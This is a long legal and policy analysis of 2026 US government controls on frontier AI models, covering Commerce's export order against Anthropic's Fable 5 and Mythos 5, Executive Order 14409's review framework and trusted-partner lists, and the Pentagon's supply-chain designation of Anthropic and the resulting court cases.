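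The department could add that Congress has tolerated broad readings of "export" before. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that Congress appears to have ratified the bureau's power to treat deemed exports as exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia extend to some cloud-based services, but they rest on a different statute, which covers "transactions" as well as exports.

Distillation is a serious worry, but it could justify a different order, such as a limit on how much any one customer may ask or a licence requirement for named laboratories. A laboratory needs answers in bulk to distil a model, and a tourist who asks a few questions does not collect them. BIS's treatment of object code also weakens the argument, because people can reverse-engineer object code and BIS still does not treat handing it over as a deemed export. It is also uncertain whether Lutnick had distillation in mind,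 since Hoefer notes that the report linking the order to this fear came from a single source.

Even if access counts as release, Commerce would have to deal with section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public three days before the order. Commerce would presumably reply that Anthropic never let anyone copy the model or pass it on. That is true, but by arguing it Commerce would come close to conceding that users never received the technology. The exemption would help Anthropic less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

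### An engineer, a student and a user in Paris

Commerce's case is strongest for a foreign employee with direct access to the weights, such as a Canadian engineer who works at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Anthropic has revealed the technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which is very likely a deemed export to Canada, though the rule would no longer apply to her if she became a lawful permanent resident. Commerce would still have to explain why a release to a Canadian risks helping, say, Russian military intelligence, or else rely on § 4817 and its unfinished process. Commerce gave up this part of the control early, when Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The public ban on Fable 5, which had a weaker legal basis, stayed in force for four more days.

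A Brazilian student in Boston who uses Fable 5 for her coursework is at the other extreme. Nothing crosses a border, so Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release of technology or source code. She sees only the model's answers, and unless one of them contains controlled technology, it is hard to identify anything Anthropic has released to her.

Commerce doesn't need the deemed-export rule for a user in Paris, because sending an item out of the country is an ordinary export. The exclusion for object code doesn't help Anthropic here, since sending object code to France is an export. But if the model stays on an American server, Anthropic sends only the answer to Paris, and under the bureau's past opinions, using the server is a service rather than an export. The answer would be an export if it contained controlled technology, just as an email with the same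 contents would be. The same rules apply to an American in Paris, whatever the user's nationality.

If Anthropic had placed a copy of the weights on a server in Europe, sending them there could have been an export, but it would have happened before the user in Paris typed anything.

Applied this way, the law would have supported an order about weights, and perhaps one about attack code. Neither order would have required Anthropic to close Fable 5 to the public. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the June 2026 order, was more favorable to the government and found its legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he had not seen the letter, and he too thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export.

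### Would another power have served better?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which most sanctions rest, covers more kinds of dealing than export law does, but it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. A 2019 executive order under the Act addresses foreign threats to American information technology, but its drafters aimed it at imports. The Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. For these reasons, the Harvard Law Review essay considers the Act an even weaker legal basis than the one Lutnick used.

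Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary holding category on its control list, and publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern. Developers would then know in advance whether their models met those thresholds. A listing would settle which models Commerce controls, but not whether letting someone use one is an export.

### Who could check the order

BIS does not publish is-informed letters, and the public learned the terms of this one only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. Until then, outside lawyers had to guess its legal basis. Just Security described the power that Commerce uses against weapons of mass destruction, but the letter rested on provisions covering military intelligence and emerging technology.

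Courts have limited power to intervene in export-control decisions. People who challenge a federal agency normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or made without following the proper steps. Section 4821 of title 50 (official text on GovInfo) exempts export-control functions from that law's procedural rules and its chapter on judicial review, with narrow exceptions.

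Congress had put a similar exemption in the previous export statute. ACUS, the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, concluded that the exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". The National Academies found that, under the same statute, general principles of administrative law might still let a court review a few of the Commerce Department's actions. By contrast, from 1988 an exporter that Commerce accused of a violation in a civil enforcement case had a right to notice and a hearing before an administrative law judge.

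If the 2018 Act works in the same way, Anthropic might have had a fuller hearing by disobeying the order than by complying. Few companies would risk the criminal penalties threatened in the letter to get one.

The exemption also affects what a challenger can argue. A judge would probably not reconsider whether Amazon's jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify the order. A challenger would do better to argue that Lutnick had no power over hosted access, or that he violated the Constitution, because courts can sometimes hear such claims without the Administrative Procedure Act. The meaning of "release" therefore matters a great deal in practice, because it is a question of law that a court could answer without second-guessing the department about national security.

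### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued over the order on 23 June. The company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order. It also said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

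Legion argued that the government had exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers statute, and claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about the suit, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

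Legion also argued on free-speech grounds that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials that the government may not restrict. That protection is in the emergency-powers statute, but Lutnick had cited the 2018 Act, so the argument would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on emergency powers. A claim directly under the First Amendment would avoid this problem. A user could argue that the order cut off access to lawful information, and the government would probably reply that it was restricting a hacking tool, regardless of what anyone wrote with it.

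The court never ruled on the question because Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls. Legion's lawyers confirmed this in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice dated 31 July. One of them, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An order that lasts eighteen days will usually end before a judge can rule on it, and the company with the most at stake had good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

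### Why only Anthropic?

The government did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same ability. If rival models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the first approach gives little reason to restrict Fable 5, while the second gives a reason that also applies to the rivals.

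Officials believed that no other model matched Mythos, which is a coherent reason to single it out. But Commerce did not state this reason in the letter or publish a test that other developers could apply to their own models. The House members had asked for such criteria, and for the results of any evaluation of other models against the same standard.

The other explanation is hostility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in court with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. In August a federal judge in California found "unlawful retaliation" in that case (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling concerned a different department and a different power, so it does not show why Lutnick acted, but it suggests that a court might have heard a retaliation claim against Commerce if anyone had brought one.

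### What Commerce has done since

Commerce withdrew the order but not the theory behind it. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That wording still implies that the department can require a licence for the use of a hosted model. Mayer Brown warned that on this reading any company with an AI-driven cloud product could face the same treatment, especially those that sell tools for finding software flaws. The firm also identified a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive abilities.

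In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, but it concerns access to chips. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

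The bureau attached this requirement to the chips, which are shipped or transferred, and did not declare every remote session an export. That is a more conventional use of export law than the June order. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old exemption for cloud services without abolishing it.

The same rule formally removed classification 4E091, which covered model weights, from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Lutnick wanted to restrict a hosted model again, his quickest option would be to send another is-informed letter based on the same disputed reading of "export".

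## Government review before release and lists of approved users

Commerce's June letter dealt with models that were already in use. Ten days earlier, on 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review meant to let officials see such models before release. By the end of the month, officials were also deciding which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They cited a law only in Anthropic's case.

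### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies sixty days to create a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to create a framework through which developers can volunteer such models for government review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

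The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't say where the threshold lies. It also warns that a dangerous model could escape review because its developer declined to take part, or pass review because the testers ran out of time.

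A developer that followed every step of the order could hold back a public release for much longer than a month. Developers give the government access for up to thirty days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long those partners have access before the public does. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, partners might receive it on 31 March, and the public would have to wait until the partners' early access ended.

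The order gives officials no power to approve or block a release, even if the NSA dislikes what it finds when testing a model. Section 3, which creates the review, states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and the order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part.

But that disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic therefore did not breach the order's wording, though it made the word "voluntary" harder to believe. A developer also could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights.

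Developers have reasons to hesitate before taking part in government review. The Congressional Research Service expects participating developers to work more closely with defence and civilian agencies, but also to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and test results. It adds that hackers will have a reason to attack federal systems if those systems hold such details about several companies' models.

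### The unpublished August framework

Agencies met their 1 August deadline. Three days later, White House staff went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only companies that take part will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. The order does not require publication, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

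Public information about the framework's scope comes from press reports. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the framework covers proprietary models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that officials were still deciding what NIST (the Commerce Department's standards institute) and CISA would do in the evaluations. The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

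A practical argument for this exemption is that without it, American developers of open models would face a delay that their Chinese rivals avoided. Chinese companies make some of the strongest open models, and they would be very unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA.

But the exemption for open models also removes review where it would matter most, because a developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Campus Technology expects the exemption to become harder to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones. By mid-July, cheap open-weight models from China were already catching up with American ones, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

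### Annex A

The government was drawing up lists of users before it had finished the framework. On 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. An attachment, Annex A, listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

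Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the listed institutions or their foreign employees. An American bank on the list could let an Indian engineer on its staff use the model, but Anthropic still needed a licence to offer it to a bank in London. In a statement to the Washington Examiner, Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (*US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026).

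Lutnick said that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. Those findings might explain why he relaxed the control, but not why he chose these hundred institutions over others. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. The passages of the letter that journalists have published give no criteria for getting onto the list or staying on it.

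Annex A had legal force because it was an exception to a binding order. Anthropic would have risked the penalties Lutnick had threatened on 12 June if it had given an unlisted foreign company access without a licence. The annex's legal force lasted four days, until Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the same day as the Annex A letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about twenty companies instead of to the public. Two White House offices, one headed by the national cyber director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, had asked it to limit the rollout, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Neither office publicly cited a legal power or threatened a penalty, so this was an informal demand.

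Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). The memo is the better evidence, because Altman was explaining the launch to the employees who had to carry it out.

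Officials had some reason to be cautious about this model. OpenAI reported that its strongest version, Sol, roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI also reported that Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

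OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's position. But Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the order against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to every later model. OpenAI had certainly seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, but it also had commercial reasons to cooperate, since it described the preview as the surest path to a broad release within weeks.

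The company complied but wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic in mid-June, also turned against restrictions. By the end of the month he was warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

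OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and he praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Without knowing what the changes were, outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the model safer.

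### Who chooses the users now?

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun to dictate which organisations could use the latest frontier models. One of the two said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme that brings companies and agencies together to find and fix software flaws. A source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of access to new models.

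A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that companies took part in tests and meetings by choice, and that they alone decided when to release a model and how widely.

This denial accurately describes Executive Order 14409, but it does not fit what officials did in June. Lutnick had decided who could use Mythos 5, and he wrote afterwards that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The denial is more plausible for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI could in principle have refused, though it would not have known whether a letter like Anthropic's would follow.

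CNBC's claim about the future has weaker evidence behind it. Its sources were anonymous, and the order describes the clearinghouse behind Gold Eagle as a body for coordinating scans and distributing patches, and gives it no role in choosing who may use a model. Elsewhere, the order provides for developers to "collaborate" with the government on selecting trusted partners, but it doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presented government approval of the companies' partner lists as fact, but its source was the CNBC report.

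The two lists from June had lapsed by mid-July, but trusted-partner status continued after that. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership was perhaps one of "the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described widespread confusion about the programme.

That month the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, on the grounds that both companies are American (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The British institute had found jailbreaks in Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so a long delay could deprive developers of some of their most useful outside testing.

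Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested records about the rules in August and sued four federal bodies for them on 1 September, according to its page *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wants the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind the programme. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government considers necessary for Gold Eagle. According to TechRadar, the group also asked for an injunction against withholding any unclassified records.

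### How a list might work in practice

Officials have not published a procedure for choosing trusted partners, but any procedure has to specify who nominates a user, what officials check and when they may remove someone. A rural hospital, for example, might want to use a new model to look for flaws in its own network. Executive Order 14409 lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help getting access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

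Before a hospital can be approved to use a model, someone has to propose it. Developers will tend to nominate organisations they already know, often their large customers. CISA has contact with more hospitals and utilities but may not know which of them have staff who can use the model well. If hospitals could apply themselves, they would depend less on developers and CISA, but officials would have many more applications to read.

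Officials would then need to check whether the hospital can protect its accounts, because anyone who stole a password would have the same access as its staff. They might also ask whether it keeps records of how its staff use the model. They would probably consider its foreign ties too, since officials were alarmed in the spring about the South Korean telecommunications company in Anthropic's programme.

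Removing a user from a hosted model is technically simple because the developer can close the account. Sensible grounds for removal might include a stolen password, repeated requests for attack code that the hospital could not explain, or the hospital's sale to a new owner. Lutnick did not bind himself to any such grounds in Annex A. If he had removed the hospital by mistake, it would have had no set way to learn the reason or ask for a review.

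The developers' own programmes have some of the same faults. Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI chose those for Daybreak, a similar consortium for its cybersecurity model. Both companies have often included major enterprise customers, as CNBC notes, so a small utility might have been overlooked there too. A company does not owe a rejected applicant a hearing either.

An organisation that Anthropic turns down can still apply to OpenAI, but one that the government rejects may lose access to both companies' models. Officials do have one advantage over the companies in that they can draw on intelligence about a partner's foreign connections.

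### Why give some users a head start?

If a model can find software flaws, giving it to defenders two weeks before the public lets them repair some flaws before attackers find them. A short list of approved users also reduces the number of accounts that a thief could steal. OpenAI also saw its preview as a way to learn whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work.

How much a head start helps depends on who is on the list. A company that makes widely used software can fix a flaw for all its customers, so a list of twenty companies could protect millions of people who are not on it, though customers still have to install the fix. Many organisations also run software of their own that no supplier will examine for them. Those not on the list have to wait while others get the better tool. This is why OpenAI could complain that a process meant to help defenders was keeping the model from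 them.

### The objections

The most basic objection is that nobody outside government knows the rules. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups from the left and the right asked the president to publish the framework, though they accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security reasons. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and much harder to justify for the conditions of membership or the programme's legal basis.

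Unpublished criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. He also imagines a president who holds back one company's model but allows the release of a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. No one has shown that either has happened. But without published criteria, it would be hard for a rejected organisation to prove unfair treatment, or for an honest official to disprove it.

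Smaller developers have a related complaint. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that White House staff generally left small and open-source companies out of their talks about the framework. Forlini's sources, however, said that some smaller companies attended the August meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the coalition's worry that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. The immediate harm is probably modest, since few small companies have a model near the threshold and open models are exempt. It would grow if a small company built a strong proprietary model and could learn the rules only just before release, months after its larger rivals.

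Allied governments face a more immediate problem, because Annex A contained only American institutions, and in August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. A hospital in Lyon may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, and attackers can reach either. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that such restrictions also undercut the administration's plan to export American AI, because other countries already want to depend on it less.

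### A proposal for published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a memo with a detailed plan for reform. It would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA, invite public comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The memo suggests four:

- The organisation has done significant work for a critical infrastructure sector and can name a specific task for the model.
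- It can protect its access to the model.
- The public benefit of giving it access matches the commercial advantage it would gain.
- It takes responsibility for overseeing and logging its use.

An organisation that does business with the developer could still be chosen, but not because of that relationship. Officials would re-examine partners periodically. According to the memo, drafting the criteria would cost $2.5 million and revising them would cost less than $1 million a year.

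It cites as a precedent CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an industry partnership that began in 2021 and never published clear membership conditions. Most of its first members were large cloud and security companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how organisations could join.

The memo also objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report whether a model exceeds the threshold, while the NSA's director keeps the final decision. The centres would handle perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year, at a cost of $30–75 million in the first year. The memo argues that CAISI may not have the staff to test so many models within thirty days. The Brennan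 Center, a law and policy institute, doubts the government's capacity more broadly, because the administration has weakened the agencies it now expects to test models and oversee threats.

Published criteria would let the rural hospital see what it lacked before it applied. But the third criterion would be hard to apply, because officials would have to weigh a company's likely profit against a public security benefit that nobody can measure well. The criteria also omit foreign ties, which set off the dispute over Anthropic's partners in the spring.

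The proposed testers would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which was in court with Anthropic for much of 2026, sponsors the research centres and includes the NSA. The memo concedes that the centres are not perfectly insulated. It also doesn't propose an appeal process, so a hospital that thought officials had misapplied the criteria would still be unable to ask anyone outside the programme to review the decision.

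## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

Most directives to AI developers are meant to restrict their models, but the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its remaining limits on military use. It did so months before the export order that took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic kept two of the limits, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

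### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts this history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's usage terms for the Pentagon were already looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick and attack a target by itself.

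In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also thought that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not have met his concern.

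On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it serve the department without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

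In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

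### What the label does to contractors

The department used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. It lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and bar other contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains.

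MeriTalk reported in April that the designation barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but let them use it elsewhere. A company that used Claude in a maintenance-planning tool it was building for the Air Force, for example, would have to remove it from the tool, but its marketing staff could keep using it. Hegseth's post went much further and would have made the company choose between Anthropic and the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported that part of the post, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it by late August.

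Within days of the designation, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

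### Whether a usage policy can be a supply-chain risk

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 is broader because it covers threats from "any person" and includes the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use.

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Section 4713 requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond before the decision, though the agency head may delay both steps if national security urgently requires it.

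Critics said that these laws were meant for hidden threats such as malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, agreed about § 3252, citing a 2012 departmental instruction that described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes a similar argument about § 4713, saying that the statute's wording shows which threats Congress had in mind.

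The technical case for the label also weakened. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The department also tests each new model before using it. By the summer, the government's lawyers were instead arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version.

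### The argument against a vendor's veto

The department's better argument concerned reliability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to either of the two limits. An officer in the middle of an operation would then have to wait for the company's answer before doing something the law allowed. Thayer (2026) defended the department on this ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

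Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Nobody disputed that the department could buy a different model. The veto argument is a good reason to do that, but telling contractors what they may use needs further justification.

The department answered that Claude could come back into its systems through a subcontractor. Judge Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this concern and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. But the rule she cited applies to companies that the government has suspended, debarred or proposed to debar, and the government does not usually take any of these steps because a company refused a contract term. The department therefore had a gap to close, although it could probably have closed much of it by writing conditions into its own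 contracts.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fulfil them before other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would have been trivial compared with the revenue Anthropic expected to lose from the designation and the related bans.

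The government had used the Defense Production Act on AI developers before, but only to get information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 invoked it to make companies report when they trained models above a computing threshold, generally 10^26 operations, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

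An order requiring Anthropic to supply Claude as it stood to the government ahead of commercial customers would have been a conventional use of the Act. It is less certain that the president could have ordered Claude without Anthropic's two limits. In the department's version of Claude, these limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the government could have said it was ordering an existing product. But the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

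Using the Act to change the model itself would have been harder still. If Claude had been trained to refuse certain military tasks, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, because it cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software. The Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. The government might have relied instead on the president's broader power to allocate services and facilities, but that would have stretched a power over who gets served first to cover what a company makes. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act could be used this way.

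Judge Lin thought the threat undermined the label, because using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. The department could answer that it valued the model but distrusted the company. That answer is coherent if the department worried about reliability, but much less so if it worried about sabotage, because a supplier forced to work would have more reason to sabotage its product.

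### The cases in two courts

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, it challenged the § 3252 label, the president's ban and Hegseth's post. It filed the § 4713 challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which is the only court that can hear such challenges.

On 26 March Judge Lin blocked all three measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during an active conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported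 that, at some point after a California ruling, Michael said on social media that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the department.

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition in § 3252, because a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He did not describe less intrusive measures to Congress, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the department's rules required it to come from the intelligence under secretary.

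The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. He added that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

Judge Lin had read similar incidents differently. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. As for the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. These facts show some uncertainty about what Claude will do but very little sign of sabotage. Since § 4713 does not require an adversary, both courts' readings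 of the statutes could be right.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought § 4713 did not authorise the exclusion (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

The First Amendment bars the government from retaliating against a company for protected speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government seriously harmed it, and that the speech was a cause of the harm. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had shown the first two, so the disagreement was about the third.

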